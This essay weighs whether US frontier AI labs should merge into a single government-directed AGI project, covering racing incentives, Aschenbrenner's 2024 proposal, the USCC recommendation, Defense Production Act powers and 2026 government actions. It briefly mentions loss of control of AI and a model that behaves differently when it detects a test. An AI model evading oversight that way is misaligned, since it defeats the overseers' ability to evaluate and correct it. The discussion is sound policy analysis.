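# Should AGI development be merged into one national project? The safety arguments and the objections

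## What would it mean to put AGI development under one national project?

A single national project for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring a country's most advanced AI work into one organisation directed by its government. The debate is mostly about the United States, where private companies compete to do this work. Supporters want the merger largely for safety. They expect it to end the commercial race, make the technology harder to steal and put decisions that greatly affect the public under public control. Opponents doubt that it would achieve this, and they worry about what a government might do with the only such project in the country.

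### The systems and the companies

AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The glossary in Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review prepared with more than 100 experts, gives almost the same definition. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in almost every field. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer correct. Many researchers think the danger is lower, but it is the main reason people discuss the organisation of AI companies as a matter of survival.

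Developers build these systems with compute, meaning the chips, data centres and software needed to train and run a model. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights effectively has the model without having paid to train it, which is why theft comes up so often in this debate.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models. The leading American ones in December 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. All five and the chip designer Nvidia met White House officials on December 3 to discuss a safety accord they had signed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

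The list is short because developing these models is expensive. Bengio and colleagues report that a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) describes a possible training run in 2030 that would use about ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Its data centre would draw five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. At such prices, only governments, the biggest technology companies and the AI firms in partnership with them could take part.

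### Why competition might squeeze out safety work

Suppose companies A and B each finish training a new model in March. Staff at both want six months to test it for dangerous behaviour, and their managers agree that this would be sensible. But A's managers know that if B releases in April, A will lose customers and the money it needs to train its next model. So A cuts testing to one month, and B, reasoning the same way about A, does too. Both models come out in April, barely tested, although each company would have preferred that both wait until September. Neither company is reckless, and each needs only to suspect that the other will rush.

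This is called racing, which means moving faster and spending less on safety because a rival might get there first. Economists' formal models of racing add conditions that a story like this leaves out. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure in the industry today, where a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Belfield adds that companies also face pressure from shareholders and from cash reserves that will run out.

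How much the pressure matters depends on the lead, which is how far ahead of its nearest rival the front-runner is in time. If A were a year ahead of B, it could test for six months and still release first. People in the field call this "spending the lead". *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the lead matters most between human-level AI and superintelligence, because that is when AI first threatens humanity's survival and when a pause for safety research would be most valuable.

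Competition can also improve safety. According to Forethought, companies have a motive to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research so as to look more responsible than their rivals, and to build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, because a customer can see that a chatbot is rude but has little chance of seeing that it behaves differently when it detects a test. Forethought does not claim to know whether these "races to the top" would outweigh the races to the bottom.

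Companies also have a reason to neglect safety that has nothing to do with rivals. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and Bengio and colleagues point out that companies may therefore invest too little in preventing it. A company with no competitor would still give more weight to its own losses than to other people's. In the example, A may well test for longer if B is removed, but only for as long as suits A. Merging the labs would address the race, but making a developer answer for harm to outsiders requires some public authority over it, as owner or regulator.

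### How many projects, and who controls them

The phrase "national project" combines two changes that can happen independently. Consolidation reduces the number of separate frontier projects in a country, at the extreme to one. Nationalization means the state takes ownership or effective control of AI development, however many projects there are.

| | Private control | State control |
|---|---|---|
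| **Several projects** | Competing companies, as in the United States today | Several state-run labs |
| **One project** | A private monopoly | A single national project |

A private monopoly would arise if, for example, one lab bought or outlasted the others. This would end the commercial race inside the country, but no public official would gain any say in what the winner did. The government might well end up weaker than before. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that, in procurement, a government that can buy capable AI from only one supplier has no leverage over it, and that competition between suppliers is itself a tool of control.

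Labs owned by the same state can still run separate, competing programmes. The United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a rival, and the two went on to compete over warhead designs.

China falls between the two columns of the table. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from June 2026, describes how Beijing steers a number of private labs through model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of compute, mostly without owning them. The article argues more broadly that who owns a lab matters less than who decides when a model is safe enough to release. In a comment below *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government will come to control AI labs, a co-author similarly distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it.

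### Forms of state control, from lightest to heaviest

At the light end, the government checks the companies' work, as in the accord that the labs discussed at the White House in December. The signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Licensing is a much stronger version of the same approach. A company may not train or release a model above some threshold until a regulator agrees, so the regulator can hold back every company at once.

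Defence contracts give the state a different kind of influence, as a large customer. The government can ask for models that run on classified networks, for security clearances, or for priority when compute is scarce. The supplier keeps its other customers and can refuse. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon resisted, and The Cairo Review treats this as a dispute over who sets such limits.

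Equity stakes are the next option. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. A minority stake gives the state income and perhaps some votes, but leaves the companies separate.

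A joint venture would go further and pool the labs' frontier work, with the government as a partner. Belfield proposes one that includes American allies and is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft under US leadership, and partner countries get access and subcontracts in tiers based on what they pay. Belfield concedes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Forethought describes a narrow version of the joint venture that would do only the initial training and safety testing of models. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which could adapt them and sell access.

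The strongest form is full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for it, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and should not be in the hands of oligarchs. A government might get much the same result without buying any shares. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, might allow the President to reserve so much compute for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the Act gives the President that much power is disputed.

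Most of these forms would do little to stop the race between companies A and B. A defence contract would give them another customer to compete for. An equity stake could make the race worse, because the government would profit when the companies grow quickly. For a merger to stop the race, somebody must control the pace of every frontier effort in the country and be able to prevent new ones from starting outside the project. Only a joint venture of all the leading labs or public ownership of one merged lab comes close, and either would also need a ban on outside frontier training.

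The other safety goals require less consolidation. Protection against theft requires strict security, and Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not provide it to several companies or require it of them. Public command requires authority over training and release, which a regulator can hold without owning the labs. Strict licensing weakens the case for a merger, because if one binding limit applied to every lab, A and B could both take their six months and remain separate companies. The safety argument for a single project therefore depends on the claim that such a rule would fail or come too late.

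### The case for and the case against

The best-known statements of the case for a single project, both from 2024, are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "The Project" and a call for a programme like the Manhattan Project by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The safety argument is that a single American project could stop to test without an American rival overtaking it, and if pooling compute lengthened the lead over China, the project would have more time to spend on safety. It could also draw on the state's defences against spies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined foreign state without government help. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, grant that it would make safeguards easier to impose and keep dangerous capabilities in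 fewer hands. Another argument concerns legitimacy, since a private board has no mandate to make decisions that could affect everybody. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects, and ranks the national one above the private one for legitimacy, security and safety.

The same ranking, which rests on Belfield's judgement rather than measurement, puts a national project last of the three for avoiding rivalry with other states, keeping the peace and resisting misuse by whoever runs it. China might respond to an American project by speeding up its own work or trying harder to steal from the project. A military programme could turn the work towards weapons and hide its failures from outside researchers. A national project would also concentrate power in very few hands, with no second lab to expose abuses or offer people an alternative. Mainly because of this last danger, Forethought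 thinks centralization would probably do more harm than good, though it calls this conclusion very uncertain. Others object to state direction itself. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management in the name of safety or security. Barnett and Scher, who want the world to be able to halt frontier AI altogether, expect a national project to carry a lower risk of misuse than lightly regulated companies, but higher risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as "high" under both arrangements. Their scale has only three steps and could hide a real difference, but on their view a merger would not clearly reduce the danger most often used to justify it.

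## What did the 2024 proposals argue?

Leopold Aschenbrenner made his case for a national project in *The Project*, the fourth essay in his 165-page series *Situational Awareness*. He published the series in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He had worked there on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. In The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was dismissed for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. After leaving, he also founded an investment fund for AGI. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned that the series relied on a lot of speculation, but considered it a useful summary of what well-placed people in Silicon Valley were saying.

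The other proposal came in November from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body Congress set up in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Its AGI recommendation is less than a page long. Both proposals invoke the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but the commissioners wanted something rather different from what Aschenbrenner proposed.

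### A forecast and a judgement

Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also argues that such a project is the only sane option, a claim that needs separate support. He twice calls the prediction his main claim, but he spends the longest part of the essay arguing for the second claim.

"Situational Awareness" bases its forecast of a government AGI project on how governments behave in emergencies. Its first example is the Covid-19 pandemic. In late February 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. The US government took longer to act on the atomic bomb, the second example. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee, which gave the physicist Enrico Fermi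 $6,000 and achieved little at first. In 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to go the same way. In his scenario, more scientists, executives and officials become convinced with each generation of models that AGI is near. Then an event alarms the US government, perhaps a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. The government, slow until then, moves very fast. The leading labs merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

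This forecast is hard to score because Aschenbrenner also describes much looser arrangements that would satisfy it. He says the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's, and by that standard a few large defence contracts could count. The merger and the trillions are a much firmer prediction. Neither had happened by May 2026, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, though the deadline runs to 2028.

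Aschenbrenner accepts that a correct forecast would not show that the project is a good idea. One of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". But if a project is coming anyway, there is little point in opposing it, and the useful work is to make it competent and start it in time. He would like it to begin a couple of years before an intelligence explosion, his term for the period when AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. That would leave time to tighten security, brief officials and build a merged lab that works. If the forecast is wrong, calling for an early project could do harm by bringing about one that would otherwise never have existed.

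### Five reasons for a state project

The whole case rests on a claim about military power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of months could decide a war. The threats he lists include superhuman hacking, engineered pathogens and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could fire them. He therefore puts AGI in the same class as nuclear weapons, though he grants that both technologies have civilian uses.

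If this premise is false, most of the argument fails. Suppose AI turns out to be more like electricity, very useful to armies but spread across thousands of products and adopted over decades. The government would still buy and regulate it, but there would be no single weapon to guard or command. The argument depends on how fast AI develops as much as on how powerful it becomes. Aschenbrenner himself says regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. So someone who expects superintelligence to arrive after twenty years of gradual progress could agree with him about what it will do and still reject the project.

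Aschenbrenner sees superintelligence as a weapon and does not want a chief executive to command it. He thinks the head of a private lab could quite plausibly overthrow the US government without the staff's help, since AI would have replaced most of them by then. He also worries about rogue employees, because the labs do not vet their staff as the military does. By contrast, he argues, courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state's power for hundreds of years. He writes that the labs' own governance structures collapsed at their first test. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days.

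Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that private executives are on course to hold that kind of power. If they are not, ordinary regulation and company law would be enough. It also assumes that public institutions would keep control of a state that has superintelligence. This is less certain than he suggests, because an AI that can replace a lab's staff might replace soldiers and officials too. Even if he is right on both points, he has shown only that the state should have final authority, which it had over Los Alamos and Livermore while the two labs competed.

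In 2024, Aschenbrenner came close to saying that the risk of theft alone would justify a government project. He thought China could steal both the labs' research secrets and the weights of any superintelligence they trained, and he doubted that the labs were on course to keep out even North Korea. He argued that a private company probably could not stop Chinese intelligence once it made the weights its top priority. Adequate protection, in his view, would require severe vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, less freedom for them to leave, work inside a SCIF (a facility for handling classified material), and physical defence of the data centres by the state.

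Much of that list needs the government's help, but Aschenbrenner does not answer Forethought's point that the government could give such help to several companies. If even the government could not hold off a foreign state, a merged project would be just as exposed as separate companies.

Theft matters so much to Aschenbrenner partly because it would destroy the lead he wants to be able to use for safety. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and twelve months ahead of the best Chinese lab. Alone, A can pause for about three months before B overtakes it. If A and B merge, the project can pause for up to twelve months before the Chinese lab overtakes it. But if China has stolen the weights, neither A nor the merged project has any lead to use. Aschenbrenner argues that the Western labs would have to coordinate to pause, and that as start-ups with the usual commercial incentives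 they might all race instead. He also wants to pool their scientists and chips, which could lengthen the twelve-month lead.

Only this reason bears directly on the number of labs. It fails if the labs can agree to pause together, or if a regulator can make them. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation as too slow because he expects the situation to change every week during an intelligence explosion. He imagines leaders whose safety measurements have become ambiguous. They are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks their decision would depend on the competence of the people in charge, and that no standard written in advance could settle it.

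But a merged project would face the same decision. Even with B no longer a threat, the news from China would still be a strong reason to skip the pause. Aschenbrenner's description of the project leader's job begins with building AGI fast. A merger would make a long pause possible, but someone would still have to choose it, and he proposes no rule requiring them to.

His remaining reason concerns threats from outside the United States. He wants Washington to stop Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to develop weapons with which they could hold the world hostage, and to shut down systems that escape control in other people's careless projects. His models are the nuclear arrangements of the 1950s and 1960s: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology.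 Countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on how they used AI would share in the benefits, and the United States would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

Only states could offer or enforce such a bargain, but they need not build the technology themselves. Governments already regulate privately owned nuclear power stations. A state project becomes necessary only if enforcing the bargain requires superintelligence and the government cannot safely get it from a company. The bargain also assumes that the United States is well ahead. If China had caught up, Washington would have to negotiate terms rather than impose them.

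### What Aschenbrenner concedes

Aschenbrenner describes himself as a great believer in the private sector who would almost never want heavy government involvement in technology, but he says he changed his mind about AGI after joining a lab. He thinks literal nationalization is possible but unnecessary. The labs could become defence contractors like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or they could form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. He expects the labs to join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Because no private company may possess a finished nuclear weapon, he calls his version unusually privatized for something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction.

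However, labs working as rival contractors would keep racing. The milder version of his proposal, though easier to accept, therefore loses the safety benefit of a merger.

Aschenbrenner also wants more oversight than the original Manhattan Project had. Neither Congress as a whole nor the vice president knew about the bomb. He would involve Congress, partly because of the cost, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. That would give senators a say in who ran the project, but they would need some other way to learn what those officials did afterwards.

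Allies would provide another check. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for Google's DeepMind lab, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and the NATO countries for their industry. The Quebec precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because Congress ended most of the nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946.

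Aschenbrenner expects companies to handle civilian uses of AI once "the initial peril has passed". Until then, national security would come first. He compares this to Boeing, which built the B-29 and later jet bombers with the military, then used the technology in its 707 airliner. He gives no test for when the peril has passed, and the officials who decide might be the ones who would lose their monopoly.

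His largest concession is that the government may not run the project competently. He expects it to arrive late and clumsily, as it did with the bomb, and is not confident that it could handle a safety crisis. He writes that whether the project will be competent is perhaps the most important open question, and hardly anybody has worked on it. This uncertainty limits how much he can prove. When he calls the project the only sane option, he is mostly comparing it with start-ups that build superintelligence under almost no control. A flawed government project might well be better than that, but not necessarily better than several labs under strict licensing and state-supplied security. He gives such arrangements little more than a paragraph.

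### The Commission's recommendation

The commissioners held six public hearings in 2024, including one on emerging technologies, and heard 59 witnesses. All twelve approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations and lists ten of them as the most important, with the AGI programme first.

The USCC's 2024 report asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, but its definition of AGI leaves unclear what kind of system Congress would be funding. The definition, which also appears in the report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), covers systems that are as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half describes something close to what most writers call superintelligence,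 and a system that only matched people would not meet it.

The recommendation contains two specific measures. The first would give the executive branch broad authority, and funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Federal spending usually depends on yearly appropriations, so a company planning a data centre cannot be sure the government will still be paying in year four. Multiyear contracts would reduce that risk.

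Under the second measure, Congress would direct the defence secretary to give a "DX" rating to items that AI development needs. DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which applies the Defense Production Act to individual orders. A supplier must fill DX orders ahead of all others. If a manufacturer had promised its next ten transformers to a car factory and a DX order came in for an AI data centre, the car factory would have to wait.

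The commissioners set no budget or deadline and did not say which agency should be in charge. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the commissioners stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy.

The commissioners also did not call for a merger. Their proposal would give contracts to "leading" companies without requiring them to combine their work or slow down together. The Manhattan Project, whose name the commissioners borrowed, also used many private contractors, but they worked under a single general, Leslie Groves. The commissioners did not propose anyone for a similar role.

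The USCC gave no safety reason either. Elsewhere, the chapter discusses safety as a subject of diplomacy. It describes China's attendance at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and its talks with American officials in Geneva the following May, and complains that Beijing has shown little willingness to limit military AI. It also reports a fear among American and Chinese experts that AI could speed up a military crisis by encouraging hasty decisions. The recommendation includes none of this, and has nothing about testing AGI, keeping control of it or pausing if something goes wrong.

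| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | USCC, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Why be first?** | To defeat authoritarian rivals and have time for safety work | To secure American leadership in AGI |
| **How many developers?** | Preferably one merged effort | Several companies under contract |
| **What would the state do?** | Command military uses, guard the weights, enforce safety norms | Provide money, long contracts and priority supplies |
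| **Theft of weights** | Almost enough to justify the project | Not mentioned in the recommendation |
| **Allies** | Partners in development | Not mentioned in the recommendation |

Both proposals assume that AGI will greatly affect the balance of power and that the United States should build it first, and critics of treating AI as a matter of national survival object to both proposals for that reason. But the Commission's unanimous vote doesn't show support for merging the labs. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, the Commission's plan could even make matters worse, because labs A and B would both have more money and get chips faster, but neither would have any new reason to wait for the other.

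### Was the evidence about China thin?

The commissioners justified the programme by citing competition with China. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Martina and Tong that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied on the day of publication that the report contained no evidence for that second statement. He found that the report, which was nearly 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only where the commissioners recommended building it.

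The USCC chapter supports his claim. Its discussion of AI, about 25 pages long, does not mention AGI. It documents a broad Chinese effort to lead in AI. In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. State-led investment in chips over the decade to 2024 exceeded $150 billion and may have been close to $200 billion. The Chinese military was buying AI for drones and surveillance, though the commissioners acknowledge that their figures, which come from 119 contracts awarded in 2020, are dated.

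A government might do all of this to build AGI quickly, or to get better factories, weapons and policing. Stronger evidence of a rush to AGI would be a state programme explicitly aimed at it, or a decision to concentrate the country's scarce chips in one or two labs. The chapter describes a national network for pooling compute, but the network is meant to give users across the country access for many different applications. About fifty Chinese companies were developing models in June 2024. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, complained that there were too many and that they were wasting computing power.

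The chapter also shows the United States ahead in most of what AI development requires, including advanced chips, total compute and models. Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing leading-edge logic chips. Industry insiders put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind American systems, and Alibaba's chairman said two years. Some analysts disagreed and thought two Chinese models had reached the level of GPT-4 by certain measures.

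The commissioners had better evidence that China could catch up. In 2019, 65 percent of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States and under 3 percent in China. By 2022 the figures were 57 and 12 percent. The telecoms company Huawei lost access to the licensed version of Google's Android phone software in 2019, and five years later its replacement was running on more than 900 million devices. These are good reasons to doubt that an American lead will last, but they do not show that China was trying to build AGI or what it would do if it caught up.

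Lovely also pointed to technical mistakes. The chapter mentions a model called ChatGPT-3, which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These mistakes suggest that no specialist checked the text, but they don't show that the commissioners are wrong about the military importance of AI. A more serious weakness is that the commissioners criticise China's state programme without explaining why one would work well in the United States. They associate central planning with inefficiency, and cite research which found that most of the Chinese government's technology investment funds fall short of their goals.

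Lovely did not claim to know that China was not racing. The commissioners received classified briefings and could put findings in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence they could not publish. One could also want an American AGI programme without believing that China has one, if being first brings large enough advantages. Helberg's remark about the balance of power is an argument of this kind. But it supports only building AGI before China does, not racing to build it. With no rival close behind, the United States could go more slowly and test more. To justify recommending a race, the commissioners needed evidence about China's progress towards AGI, and their published report did not include it.

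### The Commission's later reports

In 2025, the Commission no longer put AGI at the top of its recommendations. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to bring the offices that handle export controls and sanctions, now spread across several departments, into one "economic statecraft entity". The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* also lists this proposal first among that year's ten priorities. Two commissioners, Mike Kuiken and Leland Miller, discussed the case for it on the ChinaTalk podcast *The China Commission's Report*.

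In 2025 the argument expanded from AI to include quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles for computing, sensing and communication. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the Commission wanted a sweeping effort to keep the United States ahead in both. The reasoning was much the same as Helberg's the year before. The commissioners wrote that whoever led in these fields would control the encryption of the digital economy and make breakthroughs in materials, energy and medicine.

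The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, covers the "AI tech stack", the layers of hardware and software on which AI runs. The report makes 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language news story *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The story's headline gives AI, chips and data security as the main themes.

By then, the commissioners were talking in public mostly about keeping American chips away from China. The USCC lists several appearances around the report's release in which its chair, Randall Schriver, and vice-chair, Kuiken, warned that China could use American chips and AI to strengthen its military. On December 3 it listed another, in which Kuiken and Miller discussed tighter export controls and argued that China still could not make enough chips for its own needs. All three had voted for the 2024 report. Export controls could also lengthen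 the American lead by slowing China down, and they don't require a Manhattan Project or a merger.

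## Has the United States moved towards a single project, and is one inevitable?

By early December 2026 the US government had not merged any frontier labs or taken one over, but it had become much more willing to give them orders. During the year it shut one lab out of military systems for refusing the government's contract terms, then restricted who could use the same lab's best models. It relied on existing laws both times, and a President who wanted a single project would probably start with one too, the Defense Production Act.

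### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct private industry for national defence. The Act expires unless Congress renews it. The latest extension ends in September 2026 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*), so any later order to a lab under it would depend on another renewal.

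The Act's mildest power lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their plans for training very large models and the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order never required companies to run any particular test. President Trump cancelled it in January 2025.

A stronger power moves the government's orders to the front of the queue. The DX ratings that the USCC wanted for AI suppliers work this way. If the government used this power on a lab, the Pentagon would get the same model as other customers, only sooner. Agencies use the power regularly, and there is little doubt that it is legal.

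The broadest powers let the President require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper under the allocation power during the Korean War, and both Trump and Biden used it to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Presidents have otherwise hardly used it since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. Courts have therefore had little chance to rule on its limits.

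With these powers a President might close down rival projects without buying or seizing any company. Suppose the President backs a project at lab A, and the government orders Nvidia to fill A's chip orders first, makes the cloud companies accept contracts for A's training, and allocates most of the country's large data centres to the project. Lab B keeps its shareholders, staff and weights, and can keep selling its current model. But if its next training run needs 200,000 chips for three months and the government has left it 50,000, the run will take a year, and by then A will have moved on to newer models.

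This would work only while frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute. If better algorithms cut the compute B needs by three quarters, B could finish in three months after all, and the President would have to reserve more chips. The order would also have to cover the chips B already owns, and B might try to train abroad.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act permits such a scheme, but notes that others dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Under the major questions doctrine, judges tend to distrust officials who claim vast powers from vague wording, and the power to shut every private lab but one out of frontier training would be vast. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

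It is also unclear whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not already sell. Some agencies think it can, but Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. The regulations also let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

Rozenshtein applies this to a lab whose contract forbids certain uses of its model. The government could argue that the model without those terms is still the same product, and Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the Act slightly favors this argument. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because the lab would have to make something new. The lab might also have a free-speech objection, if courts regard training as a form of expression.

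An AGI project would test the law further, because its purpose would be to build a system nobody sells yet. The government's best answer is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

The Act has no provision for ordering A and B to merge or for seizing their shares. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A merger would therefore need a new law or the owners' consent.

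The companies might consent under pressure. A company that defies an order under the Act risks criminal penalties, so it would probably have to comply first and sue afterwards. Rozenshtein points out that a threat can change a company's behaviour even if the government would lose in court. Aschenbrenner may have had something like this in mind when he put "voluntarily" in quotation marks.

### What the government has done so far

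| Date | Step | Power used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Presidential order to federal agencies | Science agencies adopt AI, with companies as partners |
| February–March 2026 | Pentagon excludes Anthropic | Laws on the security of government purchases | Courts split, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| May 2026 | Testing before release | Agreements with companies | Google, Microsoft and xAI give officials early access |
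| June 2026 | Controls on Fable and Mythos | Export controls | Anthropic withdraws both models worldwide |
| June 2026 | Federal equity stakes | None | A proposal |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None, since it is voluntary | Six companies promise controls and audits |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement | A task force with no statutory powers |

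The Genesis Mission sounds the most like the 2024 proposals, because Trump's order compared it with the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department and other science agencies to adopt AI. Representatives of 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, attended the first official meeting in December 2025, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025). Under the programme, the government uses AI in federal research and becomes another customer for competing labs, but it does not ask them to pool their frontier work.

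The testing agreements involve the government slightly more in the labs' own decisions. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their most advanced models before public release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On June 2 Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for such reviews. The White House had still not published it in September, when advocates asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell how much influence officials already have over model releases.

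### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The government's most aggressive step began with a dispute over contract terms. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract ruled out two uses. On February 24 Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new wording.

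Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on February 26 to allow two uses of AI. The first was mass surveillance of Americans. He wrote that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. He accepted that the country might need these one day, but thought current models were too unreliable.

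According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to name it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. He called the threats to apply the label and to use the Act contradictory, since the first implied that Claude, Anthropic's model, was a danger and the second that it was essential. They are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon objected to the restrictions, because it could want the model badly and still regard Anthropic's power to limit it as a risk.

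Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act. Hegseth chose the supply chain label instead and made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from a court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. Trump also banned the company's products across the government.

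Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts have disagreed about the result. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's wider ban and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

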